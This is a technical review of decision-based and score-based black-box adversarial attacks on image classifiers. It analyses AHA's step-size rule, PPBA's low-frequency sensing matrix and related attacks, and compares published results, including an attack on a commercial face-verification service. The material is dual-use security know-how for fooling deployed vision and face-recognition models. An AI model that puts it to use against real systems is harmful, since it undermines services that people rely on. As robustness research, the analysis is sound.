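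Their replacement counts consecutive failures. BBA starts with a random step of 5% of the distance and a source step of 0.2%, and shrinks both as failures accumulate. It resets both after a success or after 50 failures in a row. Shrinking the steps helps in practice because a successful move usually leaves the point some distance from the boundary, and a short enough step cannot cross that distance. If the point were exactly on a flat boundary, shrinking both steps equally would not help, because the chance of success would depend only on the ratio a/b. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that after about 10,000 queries the rule wastes queries by resetting too often to steps that are by then too long.

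### AHA's rule

Li and colleagues object that all these rules treat every success alike, however much or little it reduces the distance. AHA instead compares two quantities for each query. The expected reduction is the length of the whole move measured along the line to the source image. The actual reduction is the old distance minus the new one. Their ratio r is the smaller absolute value divided by the larger, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Every 30 queries, AHA updates the source step using the mean of r over those queries:

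a ← a · (mean r + 0.8)²

The multiplier is 1 when the mean ratio is 0.2. It falls to 0.64 if every query fails and can reach 3.24 if every query succeeds. AHA keeps the random step fixed at 1% of the distance.

A query can have three outcomes:

- **Failure.** The point stays where it is, so the actual reduction and r are both 0. Failures therefore pull the source step down.
- **Approach.** The new point is adversarial and closer to the source. The closer the actual reduction comes to the expected one, the more the query pushes the source step up.
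- **Retreat.** The new point is adversarial but further from the source. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the walk is stuck in a local optimum. A small r then shortens the source step so that the walk can explore, while a large r lengthens it so that the walk does not keep moving away.

The actual reduction is smaller than expected because the random step slightly increases the distance to the source, by 0.005% in the earlier example. The table shows this effect when the random step is at right angles to the line to the source. Its last column gives the success rate at which AHA would leave the source step unchanged.

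| Source step a | Expected reduction | Actual reduction | r | Success rate that keeps a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.100% | 0.095% | 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.0002 | 0.020% | 0.015% | 0.75 | 27% |
| 0.0001 | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.00002 | 0.002% | −0.003% | 0.67 | 30% |

When the source step is long, each success has a ratio close to 1 and AHA's rule is nearly the one-fifth rule. Li and colleagues describe success-rate rules as the special case in which every success counts as 1. As the source step shrinks, each success counts for less, so AHA needs more of them to keep the step constant. This may explain why the success rate in their tests kept rising during the attack and stayed higher than when AHA used the one-fifth rule.

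AHA weights each success by how much of the move went towards the source. The ratio gives the attacker no more information about the victim model, because the attacker can compute both reductions before submitting the image and the model still returns only a yes or no.

The last row of the table also contradicts Li and colleagues' assumption that the expected reduction is negative whenever the distance grows. Here the expected reduction is positive, and the point retreats only because the source step is too short to make up for the sideways movement. At r = 0.67 the rule tends to lengthen the step, which is the right correction. But at a = 0.000005, r would be only 0.11, and the rule would shorten a step that is already too short.

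AHA therefore resets a to its initial value of 0.01 when it falls below a threshold, which Li and colleagues do not specify. A reset could waste many queries. If the right value were 0.0002, AHA would need nine updates, or 270 queries, to shrink the step back, and most of those queries would fail. Each failure also removes 2% of AHA's memory of past directions, so most of that memory would be gone by then.

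### Which part of the rule matters

Li and colleagues tested several multipliers on ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, leaving the rest of AHA unchanged. The last two columns give the mean L2 norm after 20,000 queries.

| Multiplier for the source step | Mean r at which it equals 1 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth rule | (success rate of 0.2) | 6.638 | 11.507 |
| exp(r − 0.2) | 0.2 | 6.154 | 11.222 |
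| r + 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.168 | 10.751 |
| (r + 0.8)², the version they chose | 0.2 | 6.203 | 10.976 |
| (r + 0.8)³ | 0.2 | 6.396 | 11.211 |
| (r + 0.9)² | 0.1 | 9.643 | 16.604 |
| (r + 0.7)² | 0.3 | 8.329 | 13.654 |
| (r + 0.6)² | 0.4 | 20.813 | 29.989 |

The shape of the multiplier makes little difference. All four versions that equal 1 at a mean ratio of 0.2 end with a norm between 6.15 and 6.40 on ResNet-50, although the cubic version changes three times as fast as the linear one near that point. Moving that balance point to 0.1 or 0.3 raises the norm by a third or more, and moving it to 0.4 more than triples it.

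A mean ratio of 0.4 may be impossible to maintain. Shorter source steps succeed more often, but each success has a lower ratio, so the mean ratio has a maximum. In the flat-boundary example without memory, that maximum is about 0.19. AHA's memory and its smaller sampling grid should raise it, but a larger cos θ near the end of the walk lowers it. If the balance point is above the maximum, the attack keeps shortening the source step until it resets, then starts again with a step that is far too long. With a balance point of 0.1, the source steps are probably too long throughout. Successes are then rare, which also weakens the memory.

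Replacing the one-fifth rule with the chosen multiplier lowers the norm by 7% on ResNet-50 and 5% on Inception-V3. The most direct test of the ratio is exp(r − 0.2), which has the same form as the one-fifth rule but uses r in place of the success rate, and it lowers the norm by 7% and 2% respectively. These are small gains for a test on 100 image pairs, and Li and colleagues give no error ranges. Even with the one-fifth rule, AHA's final norm on ResNet-50 was 19% lower than the Evolutionary Attack's, so most of its lead over that attack must come from other parts of the method.

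### The ImageNet results and the 24.3% claim

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues drew 100 pairs of images from the ImageNet validation set. The images in each pair belonged to different classes, and all three victim models classified both correctly. Each attack started from one image and was allowed up to 20,000 queries to move toward the other while keeping the first image's label. The competing attacks ran with their original code and default settings, and none used a surrogate model. The table gives the mean L2 norm, with the attack success rate in brackets.

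| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.83 (75%) | 12.01 (65%) | 32.15 (19%) |
| QEBA | 11.35 (67%) | 12.07 (57%) | 19.81 (27%) |
| BBA | 15.14 (70%) | 13.18 (64%) | 20.33 (57%) |
| Evolutionary Attack | 8.31 (93%) | 8.24 (89%) | 14.49 (64%) |
| SurFree | 6.58 (93%) | 8.45 (81%) | 14.08 (71%) |
| AHA | 6.01 (96%) | 6.20 (96%) | 10.98 (91%) |

AHA had the lowest norm and the highest success rate on every network. In their abstract, Li and colleagues claim perturbations "at least 24.3%" smaller on average for the same number of queries. That figure is AHA's smallest margin over the Evolutionary Attack, which they call the second-best method. But the Evolutionary Attack was second only on ResNet-50. SurFree, which chooses its directions from the geometry of the boundary, did better on VGG-16 and Inception-V3, where AHA's margins over it were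 9% and 22%. These ImageNet tests therefore support a claimed reduction of at least 9% relative to the best competitor.

AHA's advantage over SurFree was larger earlier in the attack. On VGG-16, the area under AHA's norm-query curve was 31% smaller than SurFree's, even though the final norms were close. Among the competitors, QEBA had the smallest area on all three networks, and AHA's area was 10% to 13% smaller than QEBA's.

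AHA's attack success rate rose slowly at first, while BBA did well early on. AHA overtook its competitors only after nearly 10,000 queries. Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to accumulated history, but this is unlikely because AHA's memory spans only about 70 queries when 30% of them succeed. A simpler explanation is that an attack counts as successful only once the image reaches the required norm, so steady progress produces few successes until many images approach that norm at about the same time.

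### Faces, an online service and small images

AHA's lead was larger on faces. Li and colleagues attacked two face-recognition models, CosFace and ArcFace, using 100 pairs of face images from the CelebA dataset and 20,000 queries per pair. On CosFace, AHA's mean norm was 1.91, 36% lower than the 2.96 of the next best method, the Evolutionary Attack. On ArcFace, it was 1.44, 43% lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's 2.51. The results do not include SurFree. BBA had a slightly smaller area under the curve than AHA on ArcFace, so it was faster early on.

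Li and colleagues also attacked the face verification service of MEGVII's Face++ platform, which returns a similarity score for two photographs along with several thresholds. To simulate a label-only attack, they discarded the score and kept only whether it exceeded the highest threshold. After 5,000 queries on each of 10 pairs, the mean norm was 10.910 for AHA, 25% lower than the 14.544 for the Evolutionary Attack. AHA can therefore work on a deployed system, but ten pairs are too few to establish the size of its advantage.

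HopSkipJumpAttack did better than AHA on small, undefended images. For 100 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 50,000 queries, its mean norm was 0.268, compared with 0.319 for AHA, and its area was 36% smaller. AHA's coarse sampling grid may be the reason, since HopSkipJumpAttack searches all 3,072 pixel values. QEBA, the subspace version of HopSkipJumpAttack, ended with a mean norm of 0.755.

### AHA in later comparisons

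Two comparisons from 2025 include AHA, each with ten times as many ImageNet images as the original test. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs. After 20,000 queries, AHA's median norm was 6.45 on ResNet-50 and 6.04 on VGG-16, close to the means of 6.20 and 6.01 that Li and colleagues reported. HopSkipJumpAttack's median was still 79.6 on ResNet-50, compared with a mean of 12.0 in the earlier test. The higher figure probably reflects a problem with the implementation or settings.

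CGBA-H, the version of CGBA designed for targeted attacks, was the strongest established competitor in the test. AHA led it for the first 10,000 queries on all three convolutional networks, but fell behind by 15,000. On ResNet-50, AHA's median perturbation norm was 18.4 after 5,000 queries, compared with 22.8 for CGBA-H, but after 20,000 queries AHA's was 6.4 and CGBA-H's was 4.2. Between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, AHA's norm fell by 5%, while CGBA-H's fell by 29%. AHA's fixed random step and coarse sampling grid could both contribute to this plateau.

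Swaminathan and Akgün's attack, TEA, was faster at the start. It moves the smooth parts of the starting image towards the source and largely preserves the edges, which helps keep the target label. TEA needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance by 60%, while AHA needed 845, the fewest of the older attacks.

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested targeted and untargeted attacks on 1,000 images against two victim models, the convolutional network Inception-v4 and the vision transformer Swin. The table shows mean L2 norms for attacks that used no surrogate model. ARS-OPT-S is the subspace version of their ray-search attack.

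| Attack | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 8.12 | 13.72 | 8.52 | 17.02 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 15.61 | 16.56 | 10.84 | 15.74 |
| SurFree | 23.15 | 18.73 | 13.82 | 13.06 |
| QEBA | 9.25 | 8.91 | 3.66 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | 11.56 | 10.83 | 4.10 | 7.81 |
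| ARS-OPT-S | 7.38 | 3.79 | 3.92 | 3.99 |

AHA came second in the targeted attack on Inception-v4, the setting most like the original experiments. Its lead over the Evolutionary Attack in that setting is exaggerated, because Xu and colleagues ran that attack without the reduced search space it normally uses. In untargeted attacks, QEBA's perturbations had less than half the norm of AHA's on both networks.

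AHA did much worse against Swin. Its norm in the targeted attack was more than three times that of ARS-OPT-S, and in the untargeted attack it lost even to the Evolutionary Attack and SurFree. In Swaminathan and Akgün's test, AHA also did worse against the transformer than against the convolutional networks. On the transformer, it trailed CGBA-H at every budget they listed from 1,000 queries upwards. Li and colleagues had tested only convolutional networks on ImageNet, so they did not find this weakness.

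## Restricting the search to low frequencies

AHA draws its random directions on a coarse grid and enlarges them to the size of the image. When Li and colleagues left this step out, the final norm rose more than when they went back to the one-fifth rule or ignored half of the past answers. The factor √d in the formula for the Boundary Attack's chance of success suggests why. Drawing directions from a subspace of only m dimensions replaces √d with √m, but the subspace may not contain all of the normal.

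### When fewer dimensions help

Suppose again that the boundary is flat near the current point. Take the boundary normal as a vector of length 1 and split it into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to the subspace. Let c be the length of the part inside. A random step within the subspace can gain only from that part, so its component along the normal behaves like cz/√m, where z is a standard normal draw. For a step drawn from all d dimensions, the component behaves like z/√d. The subspace therefore improves a random step by a factor of

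c · √(d/m)

and a move in the Boundary Attack succeeds when z > (a/b) · √m · cos θ / c.

PPBA searches as few as 1,500 of the 150,528 dimensions of an image. The square root of d/m is then about 10, so the subspace must contain more than a tenth of the normal's length to help. A random subspace contains only about a tenth, because the squares of the normal's d coordinates add up to 1 and m randomly oriented coordinates contain m/d of that total on average. This makes c about √(m/d) and the gain about 1. Searching fewer dimensions therefore helps only if the normal is concentrated in them.

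The table continues the earlier random-walk example in a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the original number and the size AHA uses. As before, cos θ is 0.1, the random step is 1% of the distance, and the attacker chooses the source step so that one move in five succeeds.

| Share c of the normal's length | Gain per random step | Source step a | Distance left after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
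| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.00009 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1 (no better than the full space) | 0.00022 | 51% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.00043 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.00065 | 9% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.00087 | 4% |

The lower rows are too optimistic because cos θ rises as the walk approaches the source. But even a moderate share of the normal makes a large difference over thousands of queries.

### The low-frequency hypothesis

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) proposed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that attackers search among slowly varying patterns. These patterns carry most of the content of a natural image, while rapid variation is often noise, and image compression formats such as JPEG rely on this difference. Guo and colleagues reasoned that convolutional networks probably learn to respond to the same patterns, so adversarial directions would be more common among them. They therefore expected c, as defined above,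 to be large for a low-frequency subspace.

To separate the frequencies, they used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes each colour channel of an N by N image as a sum of N² waves. With indices counted from 0, the wave (j₁, j₂) has a value at pixel (i₁, i₂) proportional to

cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/N] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/N]

As j₁ and j₂ increase, the waves get shorter and represent finer detail. A low-frequency subspace keeps only the waves with both indices below rN, for some ratio r between 0 and 1. It has r²d dimensions, so the formula above gives a gain of c/r.

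Guo and colleagues tested the idea by adding random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counting how often ResNet-50 changed its label. Noise drawn from all frequencies changed the label least often. The best ratio was about 1/8, which leaves 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions. If the boundary is flat, random noise crosses it more often when c/r is larger, so the test compares c/r, the quantity that matters to the attacker.

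Their white-box test gives a rough value for c. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack first without restriction and then with the gradient confined to low frequencies.

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation within a subspace is 1/c times as long as the shortest one overall. At r = 1/8, the error grew by a factor of 2.5, so the length grew by a factor of about 1.6 and c is about 0.63. A random step in the subspace would then be about five times as effective as one in the full space. The same calculation gives an even larger gain at r = 1/16, but the attack failed completely on some images at that setting.

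The choice of frequencies matters as well as their number. Guo and colleagues point out that perturbing only the high frequencies does not bring the same benefit, as Sharma, Ding and Brubaker observed in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019).

### PPBA's sensing matrix

Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, turned the low-frequency restriction into a single matrix that an attacker can add to existing methods. They build it as follows:

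1. Choose the m lowest-frequency DCT coefficients.
2. Set one of them to 1 and all other coefficients to 0, and apply the inverse DCT. The result is an image-sized wave with an L2 norm of 1.
3. Repeat this for each of the m coefficients and stack the waves as the rows of a matrix A, which has m rows and d columns.

The attacker then searches over a list z of m numbers, one for the strength of each wave. To test a candidate, the attacker adds up the waves at those strengths by computing Aᵀz, then submits x_s + Aᵀz. Because the waves are perpendicular and have length 1, the perturbation Aᵀz has the same L2 norm as z, so the attacker can enforce a limit on the norm by shortening z, without using any queries.

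For example, the two lowest-frequency waves for a row of four grey pixels are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653). With z = (0.1, 0.2), the change to the pixels is (0.181, 0.104, −0.004, −0.081), and both z and the change have a norm of 0.224. For any z, the change is either constant or rises or falls steadily along the row, so the attacker cannot produce a pattern that alternates between bright and dark pixels.

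Li and colleagues motivate the matrix with compressed sensing, a theory of recovering a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries. The signal must be sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients in some set of coordinates are zero. They assume that the best perturbation δ* is sparse in the DCT and biased towards low frequencies. They then treat z = Aδ* as the measurements and obtain Aᵀz ≈ δ*.

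This result follows from linear algebra. Multiplying δ* by A and then by Aᵀ removes its high frequencies and leaves the rest unchanged. Aᵀz therefore equals δ* if δ* has no high frequencies, and otherwise lacks only them, whether or not δ* is sparse. The recovery theorems of compressed sensing don't apply here, because they require a matrix that roughly preserves the length of every sparse signal, and A turns any single high-frequency wave into zero. The attacker also has no measurements of δ* and must find z by querying the victim model.

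The argument therefore proves that m numbers are enough to describe a low-frequency perturbation. It assumes that a small adversarial perturbation of this kind exists, which only experiments can establish. Li and colleagues also derive the same matrix more simply by writing the perturbation as a sum of cosine waves and keeping only the low frequencies.

### Tests of the matrix

Li and colleagues checked that low-frequency adversarial perturbations exist by running the basic iterative method (BIM), a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, on 100 ImageNet images. BIM fooled all three networks on every image, with and without the matrix. Using the matrix reduced the mean L2 norm of the perturbations from 4.03 to 2.06 on ResNet-50, from 3.90 to 1.70 on VGG-16 and from 5.00 to 1.86 on Inception-V3.

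The subspace cannot contain a shorter perturbation than the shortest one in the full space, because every perturbation in the subspace is also in the full space. Given these smaller norms, the unrestricted runs must have stopped well short of the best perturbation. Li and colleagues call their result consistent with that of Guo and colleagues, but the more thorough Carlini and Wagner attack produced longer perturbations inside the subspace than in the full space. The BIM test shows that small low-frequency perturbations exist and that a simple attack finds them more easily.

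Li and colleagues chose m, the number of dimensions, by experiment. They considered the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives the number of dimensions needed to preserve the distances among n points, but they had no way to count the relevant points. With too few dimensions, PPBA often failed to find an adversarial perturbation, and with too many it needed more queries. They settled on 1,500 dimensions for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception-V3.

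They then added the matrix to two score-based attacks and tested them on 1,000 images, with a limit of 2,000 queries and an L2 norm of 5. NES estimates the gradient by measuring how the scores change along random directions. Bandits does the same but also reuses its earlier estimates, and one version searches a coarse grid of 50 by 50 pixels. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack and search space | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-V3 |
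|---|---|---|---|
| NES, all pixel values | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% |
| NES, random Gaussian matrix | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% |
| NES, low-frequency matrix | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% |
| Bandits, all pixel values | 54.1% | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| Bandits, coarse grid | 74.7% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Bandits, low-frequency matrix | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% |

The random matrix gave no benefit on any network, as the gain formula predicts. The formula also applies to these attacks because a random direction's component along the gradient shrinks with dimension in the same way. The coarse grid did almost as well as the DCT, although it had up to five times as many dimensions. So most of the benefit seems to come from smooth patterns, however the attacker produces them.

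### The same idea with labels only

All of those tests used confidence scores, but a label-only attacker can restrict random steps in the same way. Guo and colleagues applied this to the Boundary Attack by drawing random DCT coefficients for the low frequencies and setting the rest to zero. They also fixed the random step at 20% of the distance instead of adjusting it, which by itself halved the number of queries. The modified attack reached an imperceptible change on ResNet-50 after a median of about 1,000 queries, a quarter as many as the original needed.

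In the AHA paper, Li and colleagues compared bilinear upscaling, which enlarges a coarse grid by interpolating between its points, with keeping only the low DCT frequencies. Both methods reduced the height and width of the sampled noise by a factor of four. The table shows the mean L2 norm after 20,000 queries.

| Random directions in AHA | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| All pixel values | 10.823 | 22.196 |
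| Bilinear upscaling | 6.203 | 10.976 |
| Low-frequency DCT | 6.515 | 10.788 |
| Both | 16.200 | 28.012 |

Each method alone lowered the norm by 40% to 51%. Neither was consistently better, and Li and colleagues chose upscaling because the DCT took about four times as long to compute. Without a subspace, AHA would have done worse on ResNet-50 than the Evolutionary Attack and SurFree did in the main experiment. In the flat-boundary example, a share c of about 0.4 gives an improvement as large as AHA's on ResNet-50, but this is only a rough guide because the angle changes during a real walk.

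Combining the methods gave a worse result than using neither. Li and colleagues guess that too many constraints limited the search. If the two reductions multiply, only 588 dimensions remain for a 224 by 224 image. The attack seems to have stalled. On ResNet-50, combining the methods raised the final norm by 50% but the area under the norm-query curve by only 8%, so the attack must have matched or beaten the unrestricted version for much of the run.

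A boundary walk can stall in a small subspace because only its random steps stay within the subspace. The source step shrinks the whole difference between the current point and the source image. In a targeted attack, that difference initially includes all the fine detail of the target-class photograph. Low-frequency random steps cannot alter this detail, so it fades only as fast as the source steps shrink it. PPBA avoids the problem because it starts from the unchanged source image and always keeps its perturbation in the subspace.

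### Perlin noise and wavelets

The Biased Boundary Attack of Brunner and colleagues takes smooth random steps generated from Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics that interpolates between random slopes on a grid. It also makes larger changes to pixels that still differ strongly from the source, and it can bias its steps towards the gradient of a surrogate model. Li and colleagues left out the surrogate when they compared the attack with AHA, but their comparison does not separate the effect of the Perlin noise from that of the pixel weights.

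*Decision-Based Black-Box Attack Specific to Large-Size Images* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses wavelets, which separate smooth content from detail and record where in the image the detail occurs. One step of the transform splits an image into four bands, each half as high and half as wide. The paper's attack, SLIA, estimates the boundary normal as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but adds its test noise only to the smooth band. That band has a quarter of the image's dimensions, so it must hold at least half of the normal's length for the restriction to help, and the gain cannot exceed a factor of 2.

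SLIA's results in targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images varied by network. On ResNet-50, its mean L2 norm was 10% lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's after 1,000 queries (49.10 against 54.85) but only 3% lower after 20,000 (9.06 against 9.34). On VGG-16, it was 16% lower after 1,000 queries and 44% lower after 20,000. In the L-infinity version, SLIA's norm after 20,000 queries was about a third lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's on all three networks.

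Wang and Wang report larger improvements for untargeted attacks, such as a norm of 14.73 instead of 28.69 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries. In those runs, however, SLIA also had a better starting point. It replaced only the smooth band with noise and kept the source image's fine detail, whereas attacks usually start from an image that is entirely noise. They did not test the two changes separately.

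### Learning the search space

Cosine waves and wavelets are the same for every classifier. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, instead learn the search space from a surrogate model. They compute the surrogate's gradients on 9,000 images, highlight the pixels that matter most to its decisions, and train an autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder's encoder network compresses an input to a short code, and its decoder network rebuilds the input from that code. During an attack, the attacker draws random codes, and the decoder turns each into an image-sized direction.

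Liu and colleagues support restricting the search to low frequencies with a proof that adversarial perturbations are low-rank. Near any one image, a network with C labels behaves roughly like a linear map from d pixel values to C scores, so every gradient lies in a space of at most C dimensions (1,000 for ImageNet). But this space differs from image to image, and a label-only attacker does not know it. The attacker needs one small space that contains much of the boundary normal for many images, and the proof does not show that such a space exists.

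Their experiments are better evidence. They ran HopSkipJumpAttack with and without the learned space on 100 images per network, until both versions were close to converging. The learned space reduced the median L2 norm from 1.63 to 1.07 on a vision transformer, and from 2.64 to 0.82 on a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species. On a network that classifies cars, the norm fell only from 2.94 to 2.51. The surrogate's images did not have to resemble the victim's. Against another bird classifier, a space learned from photographs of faces gave a norm of about 0.76, compared with about 0.60 for one learned from ImageNet and 1.81 without a learned space.

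Liu and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler alternative to the autoencoder that finds the linear subspace capturing most of the variation in the gradients. PCA did about as well as using no subspace. They conclude that the useful structure is nonlinear, but the test may have disadvantaged PCA. They kept 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images, so if each image supplied one gradient, PCA discarded nothing and kept all the noise. Their main experiments also include no low-frequency subspace, so they do not show that a learned subspace is worth the extra effort.

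Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search directly among an autoencoder's codes. An earlier approach of this kind submitted the decoded image itself, which loses fine detail because no autoencoder rebuilds an image perfectly. In their attack, LGC, the attacker decodes both the source image's code z_s and a changed code z, and adds the difference to the original image:

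x_s + G(z) − G(z_s)

Here G is the decoder. If the code does not change, the submitted image is exactly the source, so the attack adds none of the autoencoder's errors. The decoded images form a curved surface, and the difference between the two decoded images is a chord between two points on it.

Khine and colleagues argue that this doubles the dimension of the search space from k, the length of the code, to 2k. Their theorem gives 2k only as an upper limit, and it covers chords between any two points on the surface. For a given source image, one end of the chord is fixed, so the attacker can still vary only the k numbers in z.

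In targeted attacks, LGC produced perturbations with much smaller norms than its competitors did. On ResNet-50, its mean norm after 10,000 queries was 12.8, compared with 21.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 50.4 for CGBA-H. The CGBA-H figure is suspiciously high. The attack's median norm after 5,000 queries was 60.4 in this test, but Swaminathan and Akgün measured 22.8 with the same network and budget on different images. LGC's targeted starting procedure can also include gradient steps on a classifier's loss, and an attacker who sees only labels would need a surrogate model to compute them.

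### Early speed and the end point

The gain formula also implies that, if the boundary is flat, a perturbation confined to the subspace is at least 1/c times as long as the shortest one overall. For Guo and colleagues' best ratio, c is estimated at 0.63, so random steps work five times better but the final perturbation is at least 1.6 times as long as the shortest. A smaller subspace can speed up early progress further but also raise this minimum length, so the best size depends on the query budget.

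Sharma and colleagues found a similar trade-off in transfer attacks on a hardened model. With one gradient step on the surrogate, restricting an untargeted attack to low frequencies raised its success rate. With ten steps, the restriction no longer helped the untargeted attack, but it did help the harder targeted one. They conclude that if an attack could succeed consistently without the restriction, adding it only limits the attack.

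*QEBA* (2020) allows the most direct comparison among label-only attacks, because it is HopSkipJumpAttack with its test directions confined to a subspace, such as the low DCT frequencies. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, QEBA was faster early on. It finished much closer to the source than HopSkipJumpAttack on Inception-V3, but at almost the same distance on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, QEBA finished almost three times as far from the source as HopSkipJumpAttack. Li and colleagues concluded that restricting the search to a subspace speeds up convergence but leads to a suboptimal result.

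LGC shows the same pattern against a vision transformer, with these mean L2 norms for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 28.58 | 12.98 | 7.50 | 4.61 |
| CGBA | 13.22 | 5.53 | 2.96 | 1.71 |
| LGC | 11.04 | 5.58 | 3.89 | 3.10 |

CGBA also searched a low-frequency subspace here, with the height and width of the frequency grid cut to a quarter, but its final norm was little more than half of LGC's. How much the restriction increases the norm therefore depends on which subspace the attacker chooses. Khine and colleagues accept the larger norm because LGC's images score slightly higher on structural similarity (0.996 against 0.993), a measure meant to reflect how people compare images.

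The space learned by Liu and colleagues is an exception, since it lowered the perturbation norm even in long runs. HopSkipJumpAttack may still have been far from the shortest perturbation when those runs ended, so better search directions could have helped more than the restriction to a subspace hurt.

An attacker could avoid the trade-off by changing the subspace during the attack, which Li and colleagues left to future work. Guo and colleagues had already automated part of the choice of subspace. For each image, their attack starts several runs with ratios from 1/4 to 1/32 and repeatedly drops the least successful half. This picks a suitable ratio for the image, but it favours runs that progress fastest early on, and it does not widen the subspace later, when the missing frequencies would matter most.

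## The probability-driven step, and why it needs scores

With PPBA's sensing matrix, the attacker searches over a list z of wave strengths, 1,500 of them for ResNet-50. To find values that change the label, PPBA uses a random walk that records which changes to each strength have worked.

### How the optimiser works

PPBA is an untargeted attack. It starts from the unchanged source image, with every coefficient at zero, and tries to lower a loss computed from the victim model's confidence scores. The loss is the score of the original label minus the highest score among the other labels, and it counts as zero once another label has caught up. Each query involves these steps:

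1. For each coefficient, draw one of three changes: down by 0.01, no change, or up by 0.01.
2. Add the changes to z, and shorten z if its norm exceeds the limit.
3. Submit the resulting image and compute the loss from the returned scores.
4. Keep the new z if the loss fell, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Record the outcome in the table of every coefficient. Stop if the loss has reached zero.

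A step is effective if it lowers the loss. Each coefficient has its own table, which counts the effective steps e and ineffective steps i for each of the three changes. All counts start at 1. The attacker turns them into a success rate for each change v, and then scales the three rates so that they add up to 1:

rate(v) = e_v / (e_v + i_v)

P(v) = rate(v) / [rate(down) + rate(stay) + rate(up)]

These are the probabilities for the next draw. For example, one coefficient's table might look like this after ten queries:

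| | Down | Stay | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective steps | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ineffective steps | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Success rate | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| Next probability | 0.190 | 0.333 | 0.476 |

Because the counts start at 1, the attacker has tried "up" five times here, with four effective steps, and "down" five times, with one effective step. It has never tried "stay", which still has a one-in-three chance of being drawn because its rate starts at 0.5. If the next query draws "up", the probability of "up" rises to 0.488 if the step is effective and falls to 0.443 if it is not.

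At first all three changes are equally likely, so a typical step alters about 1,000 of the 1,500 coefficients and has an L2 norm of 0.32. Li and colleagues allowed a norm of up to 5 in their main test. Even if every coefficient changed at every step, always in the same direction, the walk would need 13 accepted steps to reach that limit.

### One answer for 1,500 coefficients

Each answer updates all 1,500 tables, although the attacker learns only whether the step as a whole lowered the loss. Changing a coefficient in the wrong direction still counts as a success if the other changes made up for it. The average successful attack on ResNet-50 used only 430 queries, so each possible change to a coefficient was tried about 143 times.

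This reveals little about any one coefficient, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all coefficients affect the loss equally and 20% of steps are effective (Li and colleagues measured more than 20% throughout the attack). Moving one coefficient in the helpful direction then raises the chance of an effective step to 20.9%, and moving it in the harmful direction lowers the chance to 19.1%. But after 143 tries, a measured rate has a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, so the table favours the better direction only about 65% of the time. For a coefficient with five times the average influence, it would favour the better direction about 97% of the time.

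In this example, the tables' weak preferences would still add up to an average of 44 more helpful changes than harmful ones per step. With uniform sampling, the difference averages zero and typically varies by about 32 either way. If the slope of the loss stayed the same during the attack, the tables would more than double the share of effective steps.

The measured benefit was much smaller, and two features of the method may explain this. The tables still count answers from earlier points, where the slope was different. They also favour steps that the walk has already taken, which are now part of the perturbation and may lower the loss less when repeated.

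### The 2020 results

Li and colleagues tested PPBA on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with an L2 limit of 5 and a budget of 2,000 queries per image. They compared it with a version that draws the three changes uniformly and keeps no tables, and with SimBA-DCT, which adds or subtracts one wave at a time and keeps the change if it helps. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the mean number of queries for successful attacks and for all images.

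| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 87.0% (604; 779) | 88.5% (563; 722) | 61.2% (672; 1,181) |
| Uniform sampling | 82.9% (540; 790) | 88.5% (489; 663) | 62.1% (580; 1,118) |
| PPBA | 84.8% (430; 668) | 90.3% (392; 548) | 65.3% (546; 1,051) |

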